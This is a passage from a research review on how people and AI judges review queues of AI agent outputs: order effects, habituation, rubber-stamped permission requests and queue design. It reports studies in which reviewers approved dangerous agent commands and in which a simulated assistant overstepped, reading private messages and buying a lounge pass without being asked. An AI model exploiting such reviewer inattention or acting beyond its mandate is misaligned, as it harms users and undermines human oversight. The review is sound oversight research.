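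Attitudes to AI mattered more than age or sex. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more incorrect suggestions. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but rejected more correct suggestions.

Sceptics did better partly because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions than an enthusiast does, and 5 points more of the right ones. The sceptic's accuracy is then almost 4 points higher in this task, but about 4 points lower in a queue where only one suggestion in 20 is wrong.

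A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. Participants without the bonus had no financial reason to approve everything, unlike the loan officers on flat pay.

### After a strong or weak chatbot answer

A second test comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a request and see answers from two anonymous AI models. Visitors can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. The website chooses the models, so visitors can't control whether the previous pair was strong or weak.

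In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested 916,214 of these votes for a contrast effect. If contrast affects people's votes, they should say "both are bad" more often after seeing a strong model and less often after seeing only weak ones. The researchers measured strength with a chess-style rating, in which a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds of winning. For each extra 100 points in the rating of the previous pair's better model, the probability of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a contrast effect of only about 0.3 percentage points, even when the ratings differ by 400.

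But a model's rating describes its average performance, and a weak model can still answer an easy question well. The log doesn't include the answers, so the researchers could not identify the votes that followed a terrible answer. Visitors also write their own requests, and consecutive requests may have little in common. Both would make contrast harder to find than in a batch of code changes from one agent.

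The same data show a much larger shift over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared votes on the same pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that visitors had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But when people chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

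People therefore became harder to satisfy but no worse at telling which answer was better. Adaptation level theory predicts this if better models gradually raised people's idea of a normal answer. The researchers can't separate this effect from other changes over the same months, and they can't tell whether people raised their standards or looked more closely. If the theory is right, months of work with a poor agent might lower a developer's standard even if a single bad output doesn't.

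### A dangerous command among routine ones

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people check these requests. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request.

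Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who have stopped reading may therefore approve an obviously dangerous command as easily as one with a subtle flaw.

The testers met one dangerous command among routine ones, which is almost the reverse of the situation in the hypothesis, where a flawed item appears among obvious failures. They had little reason to reject anything before that command appeared, so the experiment can't show how a rejection affects the next decision. It is closer to the searches for rare targets that show the low-prevalence effect. A contrast effect should have helped the testers, because a dangerous command ought to stand out among harmless ones. If there was such an effect, it was far too weak to make up for inattention.

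Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the swap. If testers who approved quickly also got through more requests, the late group would contain more careless people. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to protect. Anthropic published the results in support of its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

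In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, which outline what the agent intends to do. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were safe. The 13.6% figure is stronger evidence, since the researchers knew that all of those commands were dangerous.

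The figure for plans suggests that users don't simply approve whatever they are shown. A plan describes the whole approach in words, and rejecting it may be a way to ask for a different one. Developers may also think that a plan deserves more attention than one more command in a long series. So an experiment with permission requests may reveal little about how people judge longer proposals.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares queues with different shares of bad items. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

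| | People decided on every action | A model handled eight necessary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Actions each person judged | 18 | 10 |
| Share of those actions that went too far | 39% | 70% |
| Approval rate for the seven that went too far | 40% | 46% |

People approved more of the same seven actions when those actions made up more of the queue, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People in the second group also made fewer decisions and worked alongside an automated check, which may have reassured them. Few of the seven actions were obvious failures. In the first group, approval ranged from 21% for announcing the user's trip in public to 88% for calling the airport.

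The first group approved 94% of the necessary actions, but also two in five of those that went too far. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, which means they were fairly good at telling the two kinds of action apart.

### Approving more with experience

People may become more lenient with AI-written code over months as well as within a session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten sets of code changes from AI agents in public software projects. The researchers split each person's reviews, which totaled 11,429 over about seven months, into an earlier and a later half.

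| | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the changes | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Most of the other reviews contained comments but no verdict. Comments on particular lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The longer times include the hours a change spent waiting for someone to open it, so they do not mean that people read more carefully.

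Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to approving and inspected the code less. They argue that reviewers with good reasons to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code as thoroughly, and so commented as much as before. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so some or all of the extra approvals may have been correct.

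The paper offers some evidence against this explanation. Approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, and by similar amounts for three agents. But people who work with agents for longer may also learn which tasks to give them, which would improve the code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. That makes a general rise in leniency unlikely, but both habituation and better agents remain possible.

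The study did not examine what came just before each review. If habituation is real, though, it would raise false approvals even in a queue with no obvious failures. Anyone comparing an early batch with a later one could mistake the increase for an effect of the neighbouring items.

### The first file and the last

An item's position affects how much attention it gets. Code review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a five-file change. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants.

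One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other defect made a program add the wrong shipping cost for one country. People found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance. People had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of participants thought file position had not affected their results.

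In real projects, the pattern seems much weaker. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes that involved several files and counted how often the next change to a file was a bug fix, which could mean the reviewer had missed a bug. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. But position may not have caused even this small rise, because only large sets of changes have a thirtieth file, and alphabetical order may put different kinds of file in different places.

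The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people relax after catching a defect. Fregnan and colleagues found no link between finding one defect and finding the other. Their counts imply that 43% of people who found the defect in the first file also found the one in the last, compared with 35% of those who missed the first. If catching a defect made people relax, those who found the first should have found the last less often. But careful reviewers find more defects in every file, which could hide some relaxation, and neither defect was an obvious failure.

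Because position matters, a fair test of the hypothesis must keep the flawed item in the same place, whatever comes before it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people flawed AI outputs alongside obvious failures, varied the order, and counted how many they wrongly approved. Other experiments have studied similar decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent. The study compared ways of displaying the information and did not test how neighbouring actions affected each decision.

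AI output can produce contrast effects in other settings. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that seeing AI-generated faces lowered people's ratings of job candidates with real photographs. The generated faces were much more attractive, averaging 5.75 on a seven-point scale, against 2.99 for the real ones. This does not establish that a flawed output would look better beside a bad one.

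The closest result comes from research on search engines. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment by Eickhoff in which online workers judged one relevant document alongside two irrelevant ones. When one of the irrelevant documents was clearly worse, workers tended to rate the other as more relevant, so a flawed item benefited from appearing on the same screen as an obvious failure. But the workers were rating documents, and a higher rating would not necessarily have led to approval.

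Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest showing people stronger or weaker AI and then asking everyone to judge the same saved answers. The same idea would work for a review queue. Each participant would review short code changes and approve or reject each one separately. The experimenters would compare approval rates for fixed sets of flawed and sound changes, called *targets*, and would choose at random what comes before each target.

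| Item before the target | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| An obvious failure | How often people approve the target after a bad item |
| A sound change | Whether a bad neighbour has a different effect from a good one |
| A neutral item, such as a short notice to read | Whether the failure raises approval or the sound change lowers it |
| A well-written change for a feature that the project has cancelled | Whether rejecting something is enough, even if its quality is good |

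The first three conditions would test the hypothesis. The fourth would help distinguish contrast from the gambler's fallacy, and the sound targets would distinguish a lower threshold from poorer discrimination.

Half the participants would see the items in sequence, and the others would see the earlier item and the target side by side. In each layout, the experimenters would tell half the participants that one agent wrote both changes and the others that two different agents did. If distrust spreads between outputs that share a source, an earlier failure should help the target less when participants are told that the same agent wrote both.

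Some details of the study's design could spoil the comparison. Approving and rejecting should take equal effort, given what Beck and colleagues found about typing corrections. Participants should earn more for correct verdicts, because flat pay encourages careless approvals. The flaws in the targets should be hard enough to spot that some people approve them and others do not. If nearly everyone approved them, as with Anthropic's dangerous command, the approval rate could hardly rise.

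The number of judgments needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates for flawed targets in the two conditions, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 40% approval rate in Yan's first group is a realistic starting point. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 independent judgments of flawed targets per condition, compared with about 385 for a rise to 50% and about 9,500 for a rise to 42%.

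Judgments by the same person are correlated, because some people approve more than others. If each participant judges ten flawed targets in one condition, and the correlation between any two of those judgments is 0.1, the experiment needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgments as it would if they were independent, or about 2,900 from 290 people in each condition. Testing every participant in all conditions would reduce this number, but an obvious failure in one trial might then affect later trials that should have been free of it.

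Testing whether layout or source changes the effect requires more judgments. Showing that the effect is 5 points larger when proposals appear in sequence than when they appear side by side takes about four times as many judgments as detecting a 5-point effect overall. A smaller study could still rule out a very large effect, but it could not identify the conditions under which a modest one occurs.

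### What approval logs can show

Companies with review tools have long records of who approved what, and when. The simplest analysis is to check whether reviewers approve more often after a rejection. It has the same statistical problems as the studies of asylum judges and loan officers.

Agents add another problem because they respond to rejections. When Claude Code's automated check blocks a command, for example, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If it does the same after a person refuses a request, its next request will tend to deserve approval more than the refused one. Reviewers would then approve more often after a rejection even if they judged every request on its merits.

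Developers who run several agents at once could provide a better comparison. If one agent's request is already waiting when the developer rejects something from another agent, the rejection can't have changed the waiting request. Researchers could compare how often developers approve waiting requests after a rejection and after an approval. This works best when software decides which request comes next, because a developer who has just dealt with a difficult case may choose an easy one.

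If reviewers approve more changes, researchers need evidence of quality that does not come from the original reviewer to tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes. Later bug fixes are a crude measure. Rahman and colleagues found fixes by searching for words such as "fix" and "error", and by this measure, 57% of the tracked files may have had a bug that the review missed. Rejected changes also rarely go into use, so nobody learns which were sound. A better check would have other people review a random sample of approved and rejected changes without seeing the rest of the queue.

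A logged approval may also come from someone who never judged the item. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Response times can help identify such approvals, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. If very fast approvals account for most of the rise in approvals after a rejection, people are probably checking less. If the rise also appears among slower decisions, a lower approval threshold becomes more plausible.

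## Do AI judges that score batches show the same effects?

Some *AI judges*, which are language models that score work or decide whether to accept it, show the same effects. Several tests have found them more lenient after weak work or a rejection, as human interviewers are.

This matters for human review because an AI judge may decide what a person sees. A company could have a judge screen an agent's code changes and pass only the acceptable ones to a developer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, used AI reviewers on all 22,977 main-track submissions. Companies often put many items in one request to a judge so that they pay to send the instructions only once. If a broken change in the batch makes the judge more lenient, the flawed payment change may reach the developer with the judge's approval.

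AI judges are also easy to experiment on because a model can start each batch with no memory of the last. Researchers can show it the same items in hundreds of different orders, whereas a person who reads the same 30 proposals twice will remember some of them.

### Thirty proposals in two hundred orders

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject 30 research proposals. Each model judged 200 batches, and each batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order. This produced 6,000 verdicts per model.

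Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to about half of this gap could come from the study design, because each proposal appears only once per batch. If a judge always accepted the same 20 proposals in a batch of 30, each rejected proposal would leave 20 that the judge accepts among the other 29 (69.0%), and each accepted proposal would leave 19 (65.5%). The loan officer who approved four of six loans seemed to alternate for the same reason.

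Li and Ding therefore fitted a model that accounts for the quality of each proposal:

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ + βY + γF + u

Here p is the chance that the judge accepts the proposal, and θ is the proposal's quality. Y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of the previous verdict. F is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for the rest, and u is how lenient the judge is throughout the batch. For GPT and Claude, the statistical model also includes the two verdicts before the previous one.

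The effect of the last verdict, β, was negative for all three judges. Gemini's was −0.53, so a proposal with a 50% chance of being accepted after a rejection has a 37% chance after an acceptance. A 95% chance falls only to 92%, so the effect is largest for borderline proposals, as it is for borderline pitches in baseball. Claude's β was about −1.06. If a proposal has a 50% chance after three rejections in a row, it would have a 26% chance had the judge accepted the last of the three.

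The first position in a batch has no predecessor, a case the asylum and loan studies lacked. If that same proposal came first in Claude's batch, its chance of acceptance would be 87%. Claude was therefore more lenient after a rejection than after an acceptance, but far stricter in both cases than at the start. By contrast, Gemini treated the first proposal about as strictly as one that follows an acceptance, although that estimate is uncertain. Whether a rejection raises approval compared with no previous item seems to depend on the model.

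The equation predicted the results of 100 further batches well, with 34 of 36 measures of how often one verdict followed another falling within its 95% prediction intervals. But it includes only the verdict on the previous proposal, not that proposal's quality, so the judges may have reacted either to having just rejected a proposal or to having just read a weak one. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue had the same difficulty separating the gambler's fallacy from contrast.

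### What averaging over orders can fix

A common remedy is to shuffle the items many times and average the verdicts. Li and Ding show that this usually ranks the items correctly. Over many random orders, each proposal follows nearly the same mix of other proposals, and in any position a better proposal is more likely to be accepted. The best proposal therefore has the highest acceptance rate, unless the runner-up is almost as good.

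Average acceptance rates can mislead when comparing the quality of two groups. Suppose both proposals in group A have a quality of 1 on the scale of θ, while group B has one at −1 and one at 3, so the average quality is 1 in both groups. With no other influences, the judge accepts proposals from group A 73% of the time but those from group B only 61% of the time, because the strong proposal's chance of acceptance is already close to 100% and cannot rise enough to make up for the weak one.

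More data makes this worse, because the error stays the same while the apparent precision grows. Li and Ding simulated two groups with equal average quality but different spreads. A standard test on the averages gave false positives in 18% of simulations with 30 batches and 55% with 150, instead of the intended 5%. A test based on their equation kept the rate close to 5%.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the question being asked. Acceptance rates show how many proposals from each group the judge would accept, but Li and Ding want to know which group has better proposals on average, and that requires the fitted qualities.

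They also tried simple averages and the fitted equation on a real comparison, in which the three judges decided whether pairs of statistical terms were meaningfully related. Two computer methods had proposed the pairs, and an earlier human assessment had favoured one of the methods. Simple averages agreed with that assessment for GPT, were inconclusive for Claude and significantly favoured the other method for Gemini. The fitted equation agreed with it for GPT and Claude and was inconclusive for Gemini. However, the human assessment is not a neutral standard, because it came from the paper in which Li and others introduced the favoured method.

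Reordering a batch also cannot remove the influence of the other items in it. Li and Ding's batches always contained the same 30 proposals, so each proposal's neighbours never changed. Xie and Alanwar graded the same items in two sets of batches, with different neighbours in each set, and put each batch in nine orders. Taking the majority verdict over the nine orders still left 52–60% of the disagreements between the two sets.

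### A study that reports the opposite

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) concludes that earlier verdicts bias later ones in the same direction, so a run of rejections makes another rejection more likely. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each model judged every test item both in a fresh conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

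The same item appears with and without a history, so this design separates the effect of the history from the quality of the item. But the results do not seem to support the paper's conclusion. For histories that were mostly "no", the score is the change in the share of "no" answers. It averaged −11 percentage points, which means the models answered "no" less often with such a history than without one.

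Other details support this reading. In one example, a model rejected a comment all ten times in a fresh conversation and accepted it all ten times after a mostly negative history. In another experiment, two models that approved about 14% of code samples in a fresh conversation had an average score of −36 points or lower after negative answers. Their approval rates could have fallen by only about 14 points, so these scores cannot represent a fall in approval.

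On this reading, the models' approval rose by about 11 points after mostly negative histories, 10 after balanced ones and 5 after mostly positive ones. The 6-point difference between negative and positive histories is in the same direction as in Li and Ding's results.

The history had about the same effect whether it contained five exchanges or fifty. Most of the effect seems to come from judging other items rather than from a longer conversation. When Temkit replaced a balanced history with trivia questions, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 for one model and from 45 to 18 for another.

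In a separate run, three models judged all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, with good items first, borderline ones next and bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% once the bad items began. Temkit describes this as drift, but the run did not control for item quality, and Temkit acknowledges that the bad items could have received the same verdicts in a fresh conversation.

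Even the main experiment doesn't show whether the models were reacting to the earlier answers or to the quality of the earlier items. All the earlier answers were correct, so a history full of "no" was also full of bad items.

### Verdicts pull, but facts push

A 2024 study of threshold priming by Chen, Liu and colleagues shows that the direction of the effect can change with the model and the batch. They gave four language models batches of documents to rate from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search. Each batch began with either irrelevant or highly relevant documents, followed by the same fairly relevant ones.

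With four documents in each part, all four models generally gave the later documents higher scores after a weak start. For a search about the life cycle of fleas, a GPT-4 model gave the later documents an average of 1.74 after irrelevant documents and 0.88 after highly relevant ones. The correct score was 2, so the weak start made these scores more accurate.

With eight documents in each part, LLaMA2-70B tended to do the reverse, scoring the later documents significantly higher after a strong start in five of the ten searches and significantly lower in two. The researchers suggest that anchoring may explain this. The models wrote a score for each document in turn, so when they reached the later documents, their context included the earlier texts and their own earlier scores.

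The facts of past cases and the decisions recorded for them can have opposite effects on a model's approvals, according to *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Models decided refund and insurance requests under written rules. Each request came with three similar past cases, and the researchers changed the facts and recorded decisions of those cases separately. The table shows how often the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 65 borderline requests. Without past cases, it approved 55%.

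| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Denied | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions on past cases from "denied" to "approved" raised approval by about 42 points on average. But when no decisions were shown, approval was 26 points lower after strong past cases than after weak ones. The face-rating experiment found the same two opposing effects in people.

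Which effect is larger seems to depend on how similar the past cases are to the request. The past cases in the table were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. If their recorded decisions are correct, approval is 44% after strong cases and 29% after weak ones, so the effect of the decisions is larger. When Yao and colleagues used past cases modelled on a different request, the decisions moved approval by only 9 points, while the effect of the facts was almost as large as before. From the reported averages, approval would then be roughly 7 points lower after strong cases than after weak ones.

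This could explain why the studies disagree. Research proposals on different subjects are not near-copies, so a judge should be more lenient after a weak one, as Li and Ding found. Several attempts by one agent at the same code change are nearly copies, so rejecting one could make an AI judge more likely to reject the next. But a more direct test was inconclusive. When the model first decided three clear cases itself in the same conversation, its approval rate was 9 percentage points lower after approvable cases than after deniable ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

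Yao and colleagues also included a neutral comparison in which a search for past cases found nothing. Compared with that, near-copies that deserved approval lowered approval of the request by 22 points. Near-copies that deserved denial raised it by 7 points, which could be chance, and weak cases modelled on another request made almost no difference. Most of the effect came from the near-copies that deserved approval, so the results give little support to the idea that a bad item makes a judge more lenient than it would be with no neighbour at all.

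The model may have had a sensible reason to be stricter after strong cases. If three customers got refunds after playing a game for less than two hours, a fourth who played for three hours visibly fails that condition. Side-by-side review can similarly help people notice a missing safety check. But strong past cases lowered the model's approval by about as much for requests that human annotators classified as deserving approval (25 points) as for those they classified as undeserving (23 points). That looks more like a higher approval threshold than a better ability to tell the two apart.

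### Models as stand-ins for people

None of this is evidence about how people judge, because a model can reread every earlier item and verdict before each decision, while a person forgets some of them. In the German interviews, the most recent candidate had the most influence, but in Temkit's experiments with two models, five negative answers had the same effect whether they came at the start or the end of a long conversation.

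The answer format also affects people and models differently. Giving numerical answers often led to assimilation in people, but most of the models that scored documents moved their scores away from those of earlier documents.

Even when a model behaves like a person, the cause may be different. Models learn from human writing, so they could reproduce a human pattern without the expectations or memory limits that produce it in people. Training also teaches them to continue patterns in the text they are given, which could explain why recorded decisions had such a strong effect. Neither Temkit nor Li and Ding tested people on the same items, so their studies cannot show whether people would react more strongly than the models, less strongly or in the opposite direction.

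Testing several models does not solve the problem, because they can share weaknesses that people lack. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists assess criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 published papers. Pairs of AI reviewers raised overlapping points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people, and the AI reviewers had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not. Agreement among three models may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among three people, even about the quality of the work they are judging.

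## How should a review queue be put together and ordered?

A team that builds a review queue should first make flaws easier to see, then make any changes to the order that take little effort. Obvious failures in the queue may lead reviewers to approve some flawed items, but reviewers probably miss many more flaws for other reasons.

### How many mistakes could the order cause?

Suppose reviewers see 1,000 flawed items a month, and 30% of them come straight after an obvious failure. If the failure makes reviewers 5 percentage points more likely to approve the next flawed item, the order causes 300 × 0.05 = 15 extra false approvals a month.

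The 5-point effect is an assumption, because nobody has measured the effect for AI outputs. An effect as large as the 13-point gap in the German hiring interviews would cause 39 extra false approvals, and a 1-point effect would cause 3.

Reviewers approve many flawed items regardless of what they saw just before. If they approve 40% of 1,000 flawed items, as Yan's first group did with actions that went too far, they make 400 false approvals before the order has any effect. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they make 864.

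Fifteen false approvals could still do serious damage if one of the approved changes removes a safety check from a payment function. But a remedy that makes reviewers even slightly worse at finding flaws could easily do more harm than good.

The estimates below assume that there are four sound items for every flawed one and that both kinds are equally likely to follow an obvious failure. Under these assumptions, reviewers judge 5,000 plausible items a month, 1,500 of them straight after an obvious failure.

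### Should software remove obvious failures first?

A filter that removes obvious failures saves time and prevents every effect that depends on the reviewer seeing or rejecting them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require human judgement. They argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They collect proposals from research on automation but do not test them. No experiment seems to have measured whether a filter changes how many flawed items people approve.

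One drawback is that bad items become rarer, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people also looked at fewer objects per image. A developer who rarely finds a problem might similarly read fewer lines of code.

This drawback could affect all 1,000 flawed items, while contrast affects only the 300 that follow a failure. Preventing 15 false approvals lowers the overall approval rate for flawed items by 1.5 points. In the earlier signal detection example, a reviewer who expected half of the items to be sound approved 23% of flawed ones. If a filter led that reviewer to expect 52% to be sound, the approval rate for flawed items would rise by about 1.5 points, cancelling the benefit.

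But the filter may do no harm if the reviewer already judges the plausible changes separately from the broken ones. Concept change could even make reviewers stricter about borderline flaws they can see, such as clumsy code. The filter could therefore help or hurt overall.

A filter also hides evidence about the agent. In the earlier example of an agent that may have misunderstood its task, one obvious failure raised the next plausible output's chance of being flawed from 20% to 43%. A reviewer who then raised the approval threshold by the right amount would approve 28% of flawed outputs, while one who never learned of the failure would keep the old threshold and approve 57%. This 29-point difference is much larger than the assumed effect of contrast, but it arises only if the failure and the hidden flaws share a cause and the reviewer responds well to the warning.

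A sensible compromise is to filter out obvious failures and tell the reviewer how many were removed and why. The notice for the batch of eight might read: "The filter removed three of eight changes. One did not run, one deleted a required file and one was not part of your request. The filter does not look for missing safety checks."

The reasons help the developer decide how suspicious to be, since a misread request is more worrying than a typo. If all three failures share one cause, the notice should present them as one problem. If the agent has clearly misunderstood the request, the developer can return the whole batch without reviewing the rest.

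The last sentence of the notice should discourage developers from treating the filter as a guarantee and too readily approving what is left.

Even a notice could create some contrast, as a reminder of scandals did in Schwarz and Bless's work on politicians, so a short notice at the start of the batch is probably safer than showing the broken code beside each remaining change. Nobody appears to have tested this on reviewers.

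The filter will also make mistakes. It might remove a good change because the computer that ran the tests lacked a library. Developers need a way to open the removed changes, and someone should regularly check a random sample of them.

Another option is to keep the failures but put them last, where they can't affect earlier verdicts. Qarout and colleagues suggest a similar order for search results, with the documents most likely to be relevant shown first. A team could rank code changes by how many automated tests they pass. But flawed changes that fail a few tests would then move towards the end of the queue, where reviewers may pay less attention. Reviewers would also learn about the failures only after judging everything else, unless a notice at the start mentioned them.

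### Random, opposite and balanced orders

Random order stops software from repeatedly placing the same kinds of change after failures, but it doesn't remove the effect of a failure on the next item. If the batch of eight is shuffled, the payment change has a three in eight chance of coming straight after one of the three broken changes. Wang and Pananjady point out that random order makes competitions fairer on average, but each competition still has to use one particular order.

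Random order helps a team mainly by making its approval logs much easier to interpret. Its main drawback is that it scatters related changes, so a developer may have to judge a change before seeing the one it builds on.

When two people review every item, they could work in opposite orders. A flawed item that follows a failure for one reviewer would then often follow an item that wasn't a failure for the other. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested opposite orders in English breast cancer screening, where two readers examine each woman's X-rays (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). Software randomly assigned each batch, typically of about 35 women, to be read in the same order by both readers or in opposite orders. The researchers hoped that if readers became less alert during a batch, opposite orders would make them miss different cancers.

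The trial covered 1,194,147 women. The readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also disagreed about equally often in both groups. This is strong evidence about alertness in mammogram reading but weak evidence about contrast. Only about 4% of women needed further tests, so few cases came straight after a suspicious one.

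There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from opposite orders. Suppose a flawed item gets through only if two reviewers independently approve it, and each has a 45% chance of approving it after an obvious failure and a 40% chance otherwise. If both reviewers see the same order, the share that gets through is

0.3 × 0.45² + 0.7 × 0.40² = 17.28%

If their orders are unrelated, the share is

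(0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.40)² = 17.22%

The difference is about half an item a month, because a different order exposes other flawed items to the effect instead of removing it.

Adding the second reviewer has a much larger effect, reducing false approvals in this example from 415 a month to about 172. Real reviewers often miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller in practice. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second reader raised the number of cancers found in 99,013 mammograms from 616 to 698. As a result, 612 more women had further tests, and 530 of them did not have cancer.

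Researchers can go further and balance the orders, so that each item follows every other item equally often. Li and Ding recommend a *Williams square*, a set of orders that also puts each item in each position equally often. With four items, it needs four orders:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

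Every possible pair of neighbours, such as A followed by B, occurs exactly once. If A is an obvious failure, B, C and D each follow it once, so none of them has an advantage in the averages.

This works well for AI judges, which can see the same batch repeatedly without remembering it. Human reviewers do remember, so a batch of eight, which needs eight orders, would need eight of them, and few teams can afford that. The square also balances only which item comes immediately before each one. It may not balance the influence of items further back, which can matter because Claude's verdicts in Li and Ding's study depended on the last three items.

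### Would a pause help?

A pause should help if the reviewer is comparing the next item with a fresh memory of the failure. In the German grant interviews, the effect of the previous candidate roughly halved after a gap of an hour or more. But because there is no way to identify the flawed items in advance, the tool would have to insert a pause before all 1,500 plausible items that follow a failure. One-minute pauses would add 25 hours of waiting a month. Even if they removed the effect entirely, that would be 100 minutes for each false approval prevented.

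Pauses may also interrupt a useful rhythm. NIHR's summary of the mammogram trial, *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, reports that readers sent fewer women for unnecessary tests as they worked through about 40 cases, without finding fewer cancers. According to Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study*, this improvement lasted for up to 60 cases, and the researchers suggested that batches of up to 60 would probably help.

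Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reviewing earlier attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that making people wait before they answer has not solved the problem of rare targets either. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks, but mainly to reduce fatigue. Long sessions may justify a break even if it does not reduce contrast effects.

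An easier option is to put a low-risk item, such as a corrected code comment, after each failure. The German results suggest that an intervening item weakens the comparison more than waiting does. This takes almost no extra work if the queue already contains such items. However, after approving the easy item, the developer might become stricter with a sound change.

### Written criteria and reference examples

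Written criteria can turn a relative judgement into a factual one. A reviewer asked "Is this change good enough?" may compare it with the broken change before it, but the answer to "Does the function still reject negative amounts?" doesn't depend on what came before. Good questions take time to write, and reviewers may check only the flaws on the list.

A reviewer can also write down what a correct change must do before opening it. To prevent anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of *pre-commitment*, in which people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. It should also reduce contrast if the reviewer writes the requirements before seeing any of the batch. A reviewer who has just rejected three broken changes might set a lower standard.

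The evidence for reference examples is weaker, since the model essays in Hughes and Keeling's experiment did not remove the contrast effect. Reference examples may work better when someone checks that reviewers are using them. Wang and Pananjady say that standard methods are effective for large essay exams, where organisers occasionally insert essays of known quality and tell markers when their scores are wrong. These markers see so many essays that they learn what to expect. A developer whose agent changes every month may never learn what to expect from it.

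A flawed change that the team narrowly rejects and a sound change that it narrowly approves show reviewers the team's threshold for approval. A terrible example doesn't help them find that threshold, and range-frequency theory suggests that it could make every flawed item look better.

### Why test items should have subtle flaws

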